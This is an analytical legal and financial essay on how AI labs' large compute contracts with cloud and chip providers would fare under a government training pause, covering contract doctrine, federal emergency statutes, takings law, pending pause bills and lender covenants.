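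Only the government can use its stop-work and termination clauses against a contractor, so a training ban would not give a private lab the same right against its cloud company. A lab that trained a model under a government contract could put matching terms in the compute contract for that project, which would let it stop its own spending when the government halted the work.

### When the provider can leave and the customer cannot

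Published cloud terms often include a regulatory-termination clause that only the provider can use. In 2025, Amazon's standard customer agreement let Amazon terminate immediately to comply with the law or with government requests. Google's let Google terminate if it reasonably believed that continuing a service would break the law. Neither agreement gave customers the right to end a spending commitment if their own work became illegal.

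For most customers, this imbalance hardly matters, because they have promised no minimum and can close their accounts. A lab that has promised to spend $10 billion a year can't just close its account. The difference in wording is understandable, since a provider needs protection from having to supply a service illegally, while a lab under a training ban can still lawfully pay. But a clause that covers government *requests* lets a provider exit under pressure that might not count as a binding order.

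OpenAI negotiated terms that remove that imbalance. CoreWeave can suspend the service only for as long as a regulator's demand requires, and OpenAI, not CoreWeave, can terminate over a long halt. CoreWeave must also tell OpenAI about the demand immediately, unless the law forbids it, and cooperate with reasonable requests to limit the effects. On request, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge an injunction or law-enforcement order that causes a suspension. That specific duty does not cover a regulator's demand, which is the more likely source of a pause.

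The OpenAI agreement also has a procedure that could work like a small change-in-law clause. OpenAI can request new features, including stricter security than the current standards, and CoreWeave must provide them at cost plus a margin unless that would be impracticable. If a law required labs to guard their models more closely, OpenAI could get the necessary changes but would probably have to pay for them. However, CoreWeave must keep up with industry security standards, so OpenAI could refuse to pay extra once the whole industry had adopted the stricter practice.

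CoreWeave has more freedom under its agreement with Meta. It can suspend service when a "governmental demand or order" requires it, and its main duty is to notify Meta, where the law allows, so that Meta can seek a court order or other remedy. CoreWeave can also remove features after trying to notify and consult Meta. Meta can terminate after a long enough force majeure event, so it could leave the contract if the whole service stopped.

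### SpaceX's right to take its compute back

Anthropic and SpaceX can each use the 90-day exit from their contracts without a change in law, a breach or any other reason. SpaceX disclosed the exit in its first public filing for its share sale, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also claimed that SpaceX has a separate right to take its machines back if Anthropic's AI does things "that harm humanity". He wrote this on X soon after the companies announced their first deal in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The companies did not mention this right in their formal announcement. Musk's surrounding posts, which Willison quotes, were about SpaceX's willingness to supply AI companies generally, so he may have been describing a policy rather than a contract term.

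No public filing by either company appears to contain the harm-to-humanity condition. If the contract does include it, the wording would raise questions about who decides what harms humanity and what evidence is enough. A pause order covering every lab would be weak evidence that Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity. A post on X would be unlikely to add the condition to a contract that lacks it.

Musk later gave a more commercial reason for wanting the machines back. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* reported him saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity if compute became very scarce. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". He described a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period, although SpaceX's filing had not mentioned a six-month term.

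The notice period stayed the same when the deal grew, but the earliest date on which either side could give notice changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, either side could give notice after an initial three months. Anthropic's October filing, which describes the amended and much larger deal, gives initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found the same terms in the November amendment and reported no cancellation notice from either side.

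If a training ban took effect on January 1, 2027, Anthropic would therefore have to wait for those periods to end before giving notice. It would pay for roughly three to six more months, or $9 billion to $19 billion at the full rate, depending on the exact dates and how the capacity is split between the agreements. If the ban began in April or later, Anthropic could give notice under both agreements the same day.

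SpaceX could use the same right to end the contract while Anthropic still needed the machines to serve customers. It might do so if a ban applied only to Anthropic and other labs offered more for the machines. After an industry-wide ban, demand for compute might fall, which would give SpaceX more reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Either party could still leave in both cases, so the clause protects Anthropic from unwanted payments better than it protects its access to compute.

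The right to leave also helps explain why the contracts are not public. US securities regulators asked SpaceX in May why it had not filed them. SpaceX's lawyers replied that its business did not substantially depend on them, because either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and SpaceX could easily find other users for the capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### How a court might read the missing clause

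No published compute contract appears to let a lab terminate because a change in law has stopped it from training. OpenAI's and Meta's termination rights depend on CoreWeave failing to deliver, and Anthropic's right to exit the SpaceX agreements does not depend on the law.

Public descriptions of Anthropic's largest commitments suggest that they, too, are unlikely to include a right to terminate because of regulation. Its draft prospectus described the Microsoft commitment as "non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. That wording rules out a regulatory exit, but it would allow a clause that lowers or postpones the minimum while keeping the contract in force. According to the same draft, Anthropic must pay Google "the difference" if it spends too little, and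 the Amazon agreement has similar terms. Neither description mentions an adjustment for new laws, but a short summary for investors might omit one.

A New York court would be reluctant to supply the missing clause. In *Vermont Teddy Bear v. 538 Madison Realty* (2004), the state's highest court refused to add a notice requirement that the parties had left out of a commercial lease. It said courts should be especially cautious about adding terms to contracts that experienced businesses negotiated with lawyers. AI labs and cloud companies fit that description.

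CoreWeave could also argue that the parties expected the law to change during the contract, because the Meta agreement defines "Applicable Law(s)" to include laws as amended or replaced "from time to time". The parties attached no price adjustment to that definition. Meta could answer that lawyers use this standard wording to keep a contract up to date, and that it does not determine who should pay if a government bans a customer's main activity.

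The lab's better argument is that a missing change-in-law clause leaves the general law in place, and frustration of purpose does not require the contract to include a right to exit. But New York courts ask whether the party could have guarded against the event in the contract. Change-in-law clauses are common in power and infrastructure deals, so a lab would have trouble claiming that it could not have asked for one.

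Negotiating drafts could further weaken the lab's position. If the lab had asked for a right to leave after a training ban and dropped the request in return for a lower price, the provider would want to show the judge that exchange. Courts normally exclude earlier drafts when the contract is clear. But a frustration claim depends partly on what both sides assumed and which risks they accepted, so bringing one might make those drafts relevant.

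## Could the government cancel the obligation or compensate for it?

Even if a New York court refuses to add a missing clause to a compute contract, it must apply a valid federal statute that overrides the contract. Two existing statutes protect people who comply with certain presidential orders, so what the lab owes could depend on which law a president used to stop training. This choice could arise in practice because, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), reports suggest that officials increasingly oversee frontier AI through existing powers and informal coordination rather than new AI laws.

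### The Defense Production Act shield

The Defense Production Act, which officials used during the Vietnam War to put military orders ahead of airliners, protects companies that obey it. Under § 4557 of the U.S. Code, nobody is liable "for damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. This applies even if a court later holds the order invalid.

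A provider could easily use this shield if the president ordered it to give its servers to the Army for a year. The lab could not recover damages for the missing compute. *Protection against claims*, an Energy Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the shield and would help a power company that cut off a data center to obey an energy order.

A lab that stopped paying because it was not allowed to train would struggle to show that its nonpayment was "compliance", because it can obey an order not to train and still pay its bills. The lab would rely on "indirectly" and argue that the ban had cut off the income it meant to pay from. That is a strained reading of "indirectly", and a lab with cash in the bank could not make the argument.

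The lab may also have trouble showing that the provider is seeking "damages or penalties." In the *Llano* gas case, the court treated paying for gas not taken as one of the buyer's two ways to perform. A compute provider could likewise argue that it was suing for the agreed price, which is neither damages nor a penalty. The lab would have a stronger argument on this point if the provider had terminated the contract and claimed the remaining fees as compensation for breach, but the lab would still have to connect its failure to pay with the order.

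The shield does not require the government to pay anyone. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange sought reimbursement from the government for settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that the section provides immunity and not indemnity.

The next section of the Act, § 4558, suits a coordinated pause better. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies for the national defense. A company sued for breach of contract has a defense if carrying out such an agreement in an emergency was the predominant cause of the breach, though it must still mitigate the other side's loss. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that labs could use these agreements to pause training or limit how fast their training runs grow. A lab that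 joined one would still have to show that it stopped paying because of the pause and not because it preferred to keep the money. The White House accord of September 2026 does not appear to be such an agreement.

The Act probably could not support a compulsory training ban. Its allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to turn this power into a partial licensing system. The government could give scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order the other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous models. The institute considers either step unlikely and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

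The government would cite the Act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and "any directly related activity", according to the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. A court might still doubt that Congress meant a law about increasing production to let a president halt an industry. Congress last gave these powers a long renewal in 2019, for six years ending in September 2025, so a president would also need a later extension, although the shield in § 4557 does not expire.

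### The sanctions law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Under § 1702(a)(3), in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, complying with an order fully discharges, "to the extent thereof", the obligation of "the person making the same". The wording is awkward because Congress borrowed it from First World War law on enemy property, where "the same" included a payment. Under that law, a debtor who owed money to an enemy could clear the debt by paying a federal custodian instead.

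The provision would therefore protect a lab whose provider came under sanctions. If the president directed the lab to pay the provider's invoices into a blocked account, doing so would settle them. If he only prohibited payment, the lab would be safe from a lawsuit while it obeyed, but the debt would ordinarily fall due when the sanctions ended.

An order not to train, by contrast, would not discharge anything the lab owes for servers, because stopping a training run complies only with a direction about training. A second sentence in § 1702(a)(3) more broadly protects anything "done or omitted in good faith" in reliance on the Act, but a lab that withheld fees would not be relying on an order that did not mention them.

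The sanctions law is also a poor basis for a general training ban. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president's main powers cover property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He would have little power over an American lab training on an American provider's servers in Texas, unless the government could rely on something like a foreign investor's stake. The law also exempts information and informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and a lab could raise it against an order not to publish a model abroad.

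The president can interfere directly with contract claims when a real foreign interest is involved. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), an American company claimed that an Iranian government agency owed it about $3.4 million under a contract. As part of the deal that freed American hostages in Tehran, the president canceled the company's court-ordered hold on Iranian assets and sent claims like this one to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld both steps, but it based its approval of the transfer of claims on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements, not on the wording of the sanctions law.

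### Export controls and the EU AI Act

The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 was based on export controls, and the export statute does not appear to contain a discharge like the one in the sanctions law. According to Spencer Fane, the letter lifting that order offered nothing to the business customers who had lost access. It also reserved the Commerce Department's right to reimpose the controls, without defining when the department would do so.

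Export law comes closest to regulating work inside the United States with a rule that limits what American companies and citizens may support. The Institute for Law & AI explains that they need a licence to assist certain activities, such as developing missiles or chemical weapons, and that "support" includes performing almost any contract or service that helps. The government would have to extend that rule a long way to cover an ordinary American training run, and a lab could challenge the extension in court.

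The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it could begin to enforce in August 2026. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so a withdrawal order would stop sales in Europe but leave training lawful. The lab would be in much the same position as NIPSCO, the utility that could still burn its coal but only at a loss. The Act has no rule releasing a developer from its compute contracts.

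### What Congress could do that a state could not

A new statute could forbid training and also specify what happens to compute purchase contracts. Congress has ended private contracts before. In 1871, a train collision injured Erasmus and Annie Mottley, and the railroad settled their claims by promising them free passes for life. Congress banned most free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honor the promise.

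*Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1935) is closer to a compute contract because it involved a law that changed what debtors had to pay. Many bonds promised payment in gold or its equivalent, and in 1933 Congress let debtors pay the face amount in ordinary money instead. After the dollar lost value against gold, one bondholder demanded $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon. The Supreme Court allowed him only $22.50, by five votes to four. On that reasoning, Congress could cancel the fees labs owe for capacity that a training ban leaves idle.

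The main limit on Congress is the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process and requires compensation for property the government takes. Courts usually accept a retroactive economic law if it is a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose, but there are exceptions. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 statute as applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965. The statute had required the company to pay for retired miners' health care.

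States face an additional limit that Congress does not. The Contracts Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, forbids them to pass any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". Courts ask whether the state law substantially impairs the contract and, if so, whether it is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant public purpose.

A state law that postpones payment has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. During the Depression, Minnesota let courts give homeowners more time before they lost foreclosed property if they paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), stressing the emergency, the law's limited duration and the protection for lenders.

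During the pandemic, New York City made some business owners' personal guarantees of their companies' leases permanently unenforceable for rent that fell due during a set period. In *Melendez v. City of New York* (2021), the Second Circuit revived the landlords' constitutional challenge. The judges were troubled that the city had canceled the guarantees for good, had not required guarantors to show hardship and had given the landlords nothing in return. A trial judge held the law unconstitutional in 2023.

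California could therefore ban training with less legal risk than it could cancel a lab's compute bills. A general safety rule that makes a contract less valuable is ordinary regulation, but a law directed at the payment itself is open to the objection in *Melendez*. If California wanted to help labs, a short postponement with a minimum monthly payment would be much easier to defend than cancellation.

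### Would anyone be entitled to compensation?

If a ban leaves a lab paying for servers it can't use, the lab might ask the government to cover the loss. If a court excuses the lab from paying, the provider might ask instead. The main obstacle for both is a court ruling in a dispute over steel from the First World War.

In May 1917, Omnia acquired the right to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company of Pittsburgh at less than the market price, for delivery in 1918. Before any delivery, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire 1918 production of steel plate, ordered it not to perform Omnia's contract, and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia claimed a loss of $990,000.

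In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Justice Sutherland accepted that Omnia's contract to buy steel from Allegheny at a low price was property, and that the government would have to pay if it had taken the contract. But the government had taken Allegheny's steel. It had not acquired Omnia's right to buy at the low price and could not have enforced that right against Allegheny. The government's order had ended the contract, and "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". Sutherland also worried that under the opposite rule the government would have owed money on a vast number of private contracts, because it had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

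A training ban is an easier case for the government than *Omnia* because the government took the steel in *Omnia*, whereas nobody would receive the compute that a lab could not use under a ban. Sutherland listed tariffs, embargoes and drafts among the lawful acts that can destroy the value of a contract without any right to compensation, and a court would probably treat a training ban the same way.

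The Court reached a different result a year later in *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924). The government had requisitioned an unfinished ship that a lumber company had ordered, taken over the company's place in the contract, and received the ship early at a price far below then-current prices. The Court held that the government had taken the company's contract rights and owed what they were worth at the time. According to the Court's official report, the company's lawyers had argued more broadly that the government appropriates a contract by making it valueless, whether or not it later uses the contract. Under that rule, the Court would have decided *Omnia* the other way.

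*International Paper v. United States* (1931) supports a compensation claim by a customer whose capacity goes to someone else. International Paper leased water to power its mill at Niagara Falls. The War Department requisitioned the power and let the power company sell it to selected private firms for war work, and the mill lost its water. The U.S. Supreme Court awarded International Paper compensation and distinguished *Omnia*.

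A lab would have a comparable claim if the government moved its servers to a defense contractor for cybersecurity work. But International Paper's right to the water counted as real estate under New York law, so a lab that leased a whole data center would have a stronger claim than one that bought computing as a service.

The argument against applying *Omnia* would be strongest if Congress canceled the labs' bills to help them. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), owners of low-income apartment buildings had contracts that let them repay their mortgages after 20 years and then charge market rents. Congress later restricted repayment to keep the apartments affordable. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most large compensation claims against the government, held that this was a taking. The court distinguished *Omnia* because Congress had targeted the contract right itself,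 so the owners' loss was not a side effect of some other measure.

A provider could make the same argument about a statute that canceled payment for idle compute. The more clearly Congress released the labs, the stronger the provider's claim against the government would be. A training ban that never mentioned contracts would lower the government's risk of having to compensate providers, but raise the labs' risk of still owing payment.

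The provider might still lose. In 2007, the Federal Circuit ruled in a later appeal over the same housing laws that judges must compare an owner's loss with the value of the whole property. In the invented example, canceling the fees for idle capacity would cost the provider $6 billion of a $50 billion contract, or 12%. Courts often refuse compensation for much larger percentage losses.

Congress could weaken the government's defense against a compensation claim by making the provider keep serving a lab that wasn't paying. During the pandemic, a federal order stopped landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let the landlords sue for compensation, treating the order as if it had forced them to let other people occupy their property. A provider whose servers were full of a nonpaying lab's work would cite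 that decision. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the provider switch off the machines or rent them to someone else.

A government can also choose to pay. In 2011, Germany passed a law to speed up its exit from nuclear power. Its Constitutional Court later held that the law should have compensated power companies for some unused production rights and wasted investments. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. A pause law could create a fund to compensate companies for idle compute.

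### Two pandemic laws

In April 2020, Singapore's parliament passed a law to protect businesses that could not meet certain contracts because of COVID-19. It covered commercial leases, some business loans, and construction, event and tourism contracts, among others, if they were signed before March 25, 2020. A business that sent the required notice was protected for about six months at first. During that time, the other side could not sue, start insolvency proceedings or end a lease over unpaid rent. Government-appointed assessors decided disputes without lawyers, and their decisions could not be appealed.

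This part of the law stopped enforcement but did not cancel the debt, so a tenant still owed the rent when the protection ended. In June 2020, Singapore added a separate scheme that made landlords waive some rent for eligible small businesses, and the government funded part of the cost.

A similar law would help a lab most if the ban had left it short of cash. Singapore protected only those who were *unable* to perform, and the pandemic had to be a material cause. A lab that could afford its compute bill would therefore not qualify. Even if a lab did qualify, it would face a very large bill when the protection ended.

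Germany took a different approach. Section 313 of its Civil Code lets a court adjust a contract if its basis has changed so seriously that a party can't reasonably be held to the original terms. Under a December 2020 law, courts presumed that the basis of a commercial lease had changed if government pandemic measures closed the premises or considerably restricted their use. A tenant still had to show that paying full rent would be unreasonable.

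The Federal Court of Justice explained how to apply that test on January 12, 2022. A textile retailer in Saxony had closed its store from March 19 to April 19, 2020, and withheld the April rent of €7,854. A regional appeals court cut the rent in half because neither side had caused the pandemic. The Federal Court of Justice agreed that the rent might need adjusting, but it set the decision aside because automatically halving the rent was too crude. Judges had to consider the revenue lost at that store, what the tenant did or could have done to reduce its losses, and any state aid or insurance money it received. The tenant did not have to be close to insolvency to get a reduction.

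An American law modeled on Germany's would let a judge reduce the fee without ending the contract, which frustration of purpose does not. But a lab that had used 60% of its capacity for training would not automatically get 60% off. The judge would consider how much of the training capacity the lab had moved, or could have moved, to serving customers, and could divide the cost of the rest in whatever proportion seemed fair.

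The table applies several possible laws to the invented twelve-month ban. It assumes that the lab converts none of its training capacity.

| What the law provides | What the lab pays | Likely constitutional objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bans training and does not mention contracts | $10 billion | Weak, because of *Omnia* |
| Postpones fees for idle capacity | $4 billion during the ban and $6 billion afterwards | Weak if the delay is short |
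| Lets a judge reduce fees for idle capacity | Between $4 billion and $10 billion | Moderate; a state law must also satisfy the Contracts Clause |
| Cancels fees for idle capacity | $4 billion | Strongest, especially against a state |
| Has the government pay for idle capacity | $4 billion, with up to $6 billion from taxpayers | None from the provider if it is paid in full |

### What the pause bills provide

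The proposal closest to the hypothetical ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that had not yet been released.

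The pause has no end date, so a lab would have a better frustration argument than under a fixed twelve-month pause. But Casar has promised that the bill would not take away people's ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), so labs would still have lawful work for their servers. Accounts of the bill describe federal charters for AI companies and prison terms of up to 20 years but mention no relief for existing compute contracts. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

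The FRONTIER Act would allow shorter halts. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. If an order idled all the training capacity in the invented example for 90 days, the lab would owe about $1.5 billion in fees for that capacity. Since each order would apply to a particular model, the lab could probably use some of the servers to train another.

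The summary mentions neither contract relief nor compensation. It also describes these orders as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the final law kept that rule, the government could not use the Defense Production Act for such a halt, and companies would lose the Act's protection against contract claims unless Congress enacted a new one.

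The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, is the bill that would most directly stop providers from delivering compute. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Existing servers could keep running, and labs could keep training on them. Because the definition of a data center includes server racks, a provider might not be able to install new machines even in a finished building.

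The bill does not address existing compute contracts or compensation. Labs that pay only as capacity arrives, as Anthropic does under its largest cloud contracts, would owe nothing for capacity that was never delivered. The bill's findings might also hurt the labs in court. They quote Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind supporting a slowdown if others joined, and a provider could use those quotations to argue that the labs had foreseen a halt.

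An international agreement would raise the same questions later. American courts do not enforce a treaty against private companies unless the treaty was meant to take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty banning training might therefore have no effect on compute contracts until Congress passed such a law, which would be the natural place for any contract relief.

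Some treaty proposals would also affect AI chips. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, published a draft agreement that would limit training runs and gather large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. If the US government carried out such a plan by seizing a provider's chips, the provider would have a much stronger claim to compensation than Omnia had, because the government would be taking the provider's own equipment.

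## Who bears the loss if the lab stops paying?

If a law or judgment releases a lab from paying for idle compute, the lab's compute provider still owes its own rent and loan payments. The provider's landlord often has loans to repay too.

Project Jupiter, a data center campus under construction in southern New Mexico, shows how many companies can depend on one lab. OpenAI will use the chips and Oracle will own them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Oracle is to rent the campus from STACK Infrastructure, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, and that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project. About 20 banks lent another $18 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

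If OpenAI stopped paying once the campus was open, Oracle would lose the income but still owe the rent. Oracle's shareholders would bear the loss for as long as Oracle kept paying. If Oracle stopped too, Blue Owl's investors would lose their return. The banks would lose money only if what was left could not repay the loan.

### Why the lab's excuse does not help the provider

Each of these contracts has its own parties, terms and purpose. Suppose a court excuses a lab because a training ban has defeated the purpose of its compute contract. The purpose of the provider's lease is to house servers, which the provider can still lawfully do. Its excuse for not paying rent would be that it had lost a customer, and courts rejected similar excuses from the Savoy Hilton's owner and from Krug, the gear-box buyer.

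The provider would have a better argument against owing rent if the government closed the whole site, because the provider could not use the building. But the traditional rule favors landlords. In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), an English court made a tenant pay rent for a period when an invading army had driven him off the land. Modern courts are more flexible, so landlords and their lenders prefer to settle the point in the lease.

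### Rent that is due come hell or high water

A hell-or-high-water clause makes payment due whatever happens to the asset. The tenant typically promises to keep paying rent even if the equipment fails, the manufacturer breaks a promise or a government restricts how the tenant may use the equipment. Banks want this clause because they finance the chips but do not design or run them, and they do not want to lose their repayments over a problem with the chips.

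For equipment, section 2A-407 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives financiers much the same protection even if the lease has no such clause. It applies to a finance lease, which has three main features:

1. The company leasing out the equipment did not select, make or supply it.
2. That company acquired the equipment for the purposes of the lease.
3. The customer had a chance to learn what the supplier had promised before committing itself.

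Once a business customer accepts the equipment, its promises under the lease become "irrevocable and independent". It can't cancel them or claim an excuse without the other side's consent. If the chips are faulty, the customer must keep paying the financier and sue the supplier.

Anthropic's $63 billion arrangement with Broadcom may fit this description, since a separately financed company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If it does, a training ban would not excuse Anthropic from paying rent on chips it had already accepted. The statute would not yet make the rent unconditional for chips still in the factory, but the lease itself could.

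CoreWeave could not use section 2A-407 against OpenAI, even if a court treated their agreement as a lease of servers, because CoreWeave selects and supplies the servers itself. The section also doesn't cover building leases, so a landlord needs a clause in the lease to get the same protection. Under a supply ban, a provider whose lease has such a clause could owe full rent on a building from which it was not allowed to sell anything.

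### How CoreWeave's lenders rely on OpenAI

Some lenders tie the loan to the lab's contract. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) revises a July 2025 loan to two CoreWeave subsidiaries. CoreWeave assigned one of them its rights under an OpenAI order form and the related part of a March 2025 master agreement. OpenAI signed a separate master agreement in May 2025, and its terms may differ. CoreWeave guarantees the loan, so the lenders can also pursue the parent company.

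Since February 2026, the loan has included a monthly test called the contract realization ratio. It takes what the subsidiaries billed or received under the OpenAI agreement over three months, adds any new equity, and divides the total by the cash they had forecast. The result must be at least 0.85.

The provider in the invented example would fail this test if a court excused the lab on the idle 60% of its capacity. It would bill $1 billion a quarter instead of $2.5 billion, which would bring the ratio to 0.40. Its parent would have to add $1.125 billion of equity every quarter to reach 0.85. Since October 28, 2026, CoreWeave has been able to use equity this way in at most three months out of any four, so equity alone would not get it through a twelve-month ban. Breaching this kind of test ordinarily lets lenders stop advancing money and demand early repayment. If a ban excused the lab on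 only 15% of its capacity, the ratio would be exactly 0.85.

The test is less sensitive to a lab that simply refuses to pay, because it counts amounts billed as well as amounts received. The provider could keep sending full invoices and pass the test for a while without collecting anything. A separate test, starting in October 2027, requires a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.40. Lenders normally calculate that ratio by dividing cash income after running costs by the loan payments due.

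Resale income might not help with the contract realization ratio either. The formula counts new equity and payments under the OpenAI agreement, but does not list payments from a replacement customer. A provider that replaced all of its lost income might still need its lenders to agree to count the new income.

The formula also compares bills from months 1 to 3 with cash forecast for months 13 to 15, on a "net 360 basis". This suggests OpenAI has about 360 days to pay each invoice. On such terms, invoices due when a ban began would be for servers the lab had used about a year earlier, so the ban would give it no reason to withhold payment. If the ban excused later fees, the provider would run short of cash about a year after its billing fell.

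### Oracle's notice on Project Jupiter

On September 24, 2026, news broke that Oracle had sent STACK a force majeure notice. Reuters' source blamed delays in securing power and said the project was running a year late. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle publicly insisted the project was on schedule. The site is to run on gas-powered fuel cells, which need a pipeline and a state air-quality permit.

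Oracle wanted to delay its rent if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening, not to leave the project. Free Press Journal reported that the deferral could last three years, but that Oracle would still owe certain costs in the meantime and rent for the full lease term afterwards. The notice would therefore postpone the landlord's income without cancelling it.

That relief is hard to reconcile with the Wall Street Journal's account of the lease, as summarized in an investment blog post, *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026). According to the post, Oracle is responsible for securing power, cannot terminate the lease, and must pay rent whether or not the site has power. Both accounts could be right if force majeure can delay the start of rent but cannot interrupt it afterward. A government halt during construction might then give Oracle more time,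 while a halt after opening would not reduce its rent. The lease does not appear to be public, and no court has ruled on the notice.

The notice did not put the $18 billion loan into default, but Free Press Journal reported that the debt was trading below 90 cents on the dollar. At 90 cents, the lenders' paper loss on the whole loan would be $1.8 billion. According to Salas (2026), in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, the Financial Times described the debt as "under strain".

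The notice was probably only one reason for the low price. US interest rates had risen to levels last seen two decades earlier, and banks were already having trouble selling loans that depended on Oracle. Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit* reported in April that many potential buyers had reached their limits on exposure to a single company. These Oracle-dependent loans financed data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, so trouble at one large customer could reduce the value of loans for several sites.

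According to Reuters, the notice also affected financing talks for other data centers, including one that SB Energy is developing in Ohio to serve OpenAI. Oracle had not missed a payment, and SB Energy was not a party to the New Mexico lease. A pause order could similarly make borrowing harder for other developers well before any lab defaulted.

By early December, the power supply was still unsettled:

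- **Court challenges.** The New Mexico Supreme Court temporarily paused the air-permit proceedings in August, then rejected the challenges and lifted the pause in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*. Lawsuits over the project continued, including one about the county meeting that approved $165 billion in bonds, as KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026) reported.
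- **The air permit.** Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, reported that construction of the on-site power system had not begun because the developers were waiting for this permit. In November, the company building the system gave up its right to a decision by the 23rd to avoid a possible denial, according to Ashraf, in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. The state scheduled a hearing for early December.
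- **A grid connection.** Oracle also proposed connecting the site to El Paso Electric for late construction, initial testing and emergency backup. County commissioners were due to vote on December 8, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). Under Oracle's offer, the project would pay its grid and energy costs regardless of how much power it used.

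If the county accepts that offer, the project will have another bill to pay even if a government halt leaves the servers idle.

### What reselling the idle capacity would bring in

If a court excuses the lab from paying for the idle 60% of capacity, the provider in the example receives $4 billion a year but owes $6.5 billion in debt service and rent. Reselling the idle capacity at half the original price would add $3 billion, enough to cover the shortfall. Reselling it at a quarter of the original price would add $1.5 billion, leaving the provider $1 billion short.

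The provider also needs electricity to run the resold machines. As before, we assume the training share of the capacity uses $800 million of electricity a year, and the table applies the same rate to the rest.

| Resale price | Total income | Left after debt service and rent | Left after electricity too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resale | $4.0 billion | −$2.5 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| A quarter of the original price | $5.5 billion | −$1.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |
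| Half | $7.0 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Three quarters | $8.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion |

At half the original price, the provider can pay its lenders and landlord but not its full electricity bill. It needs about 64% to cover all three. If the best offer is a quarter of the original price, it should still accept, because running the machines would add $1.5 billion in income and $800 million in electricity costs.

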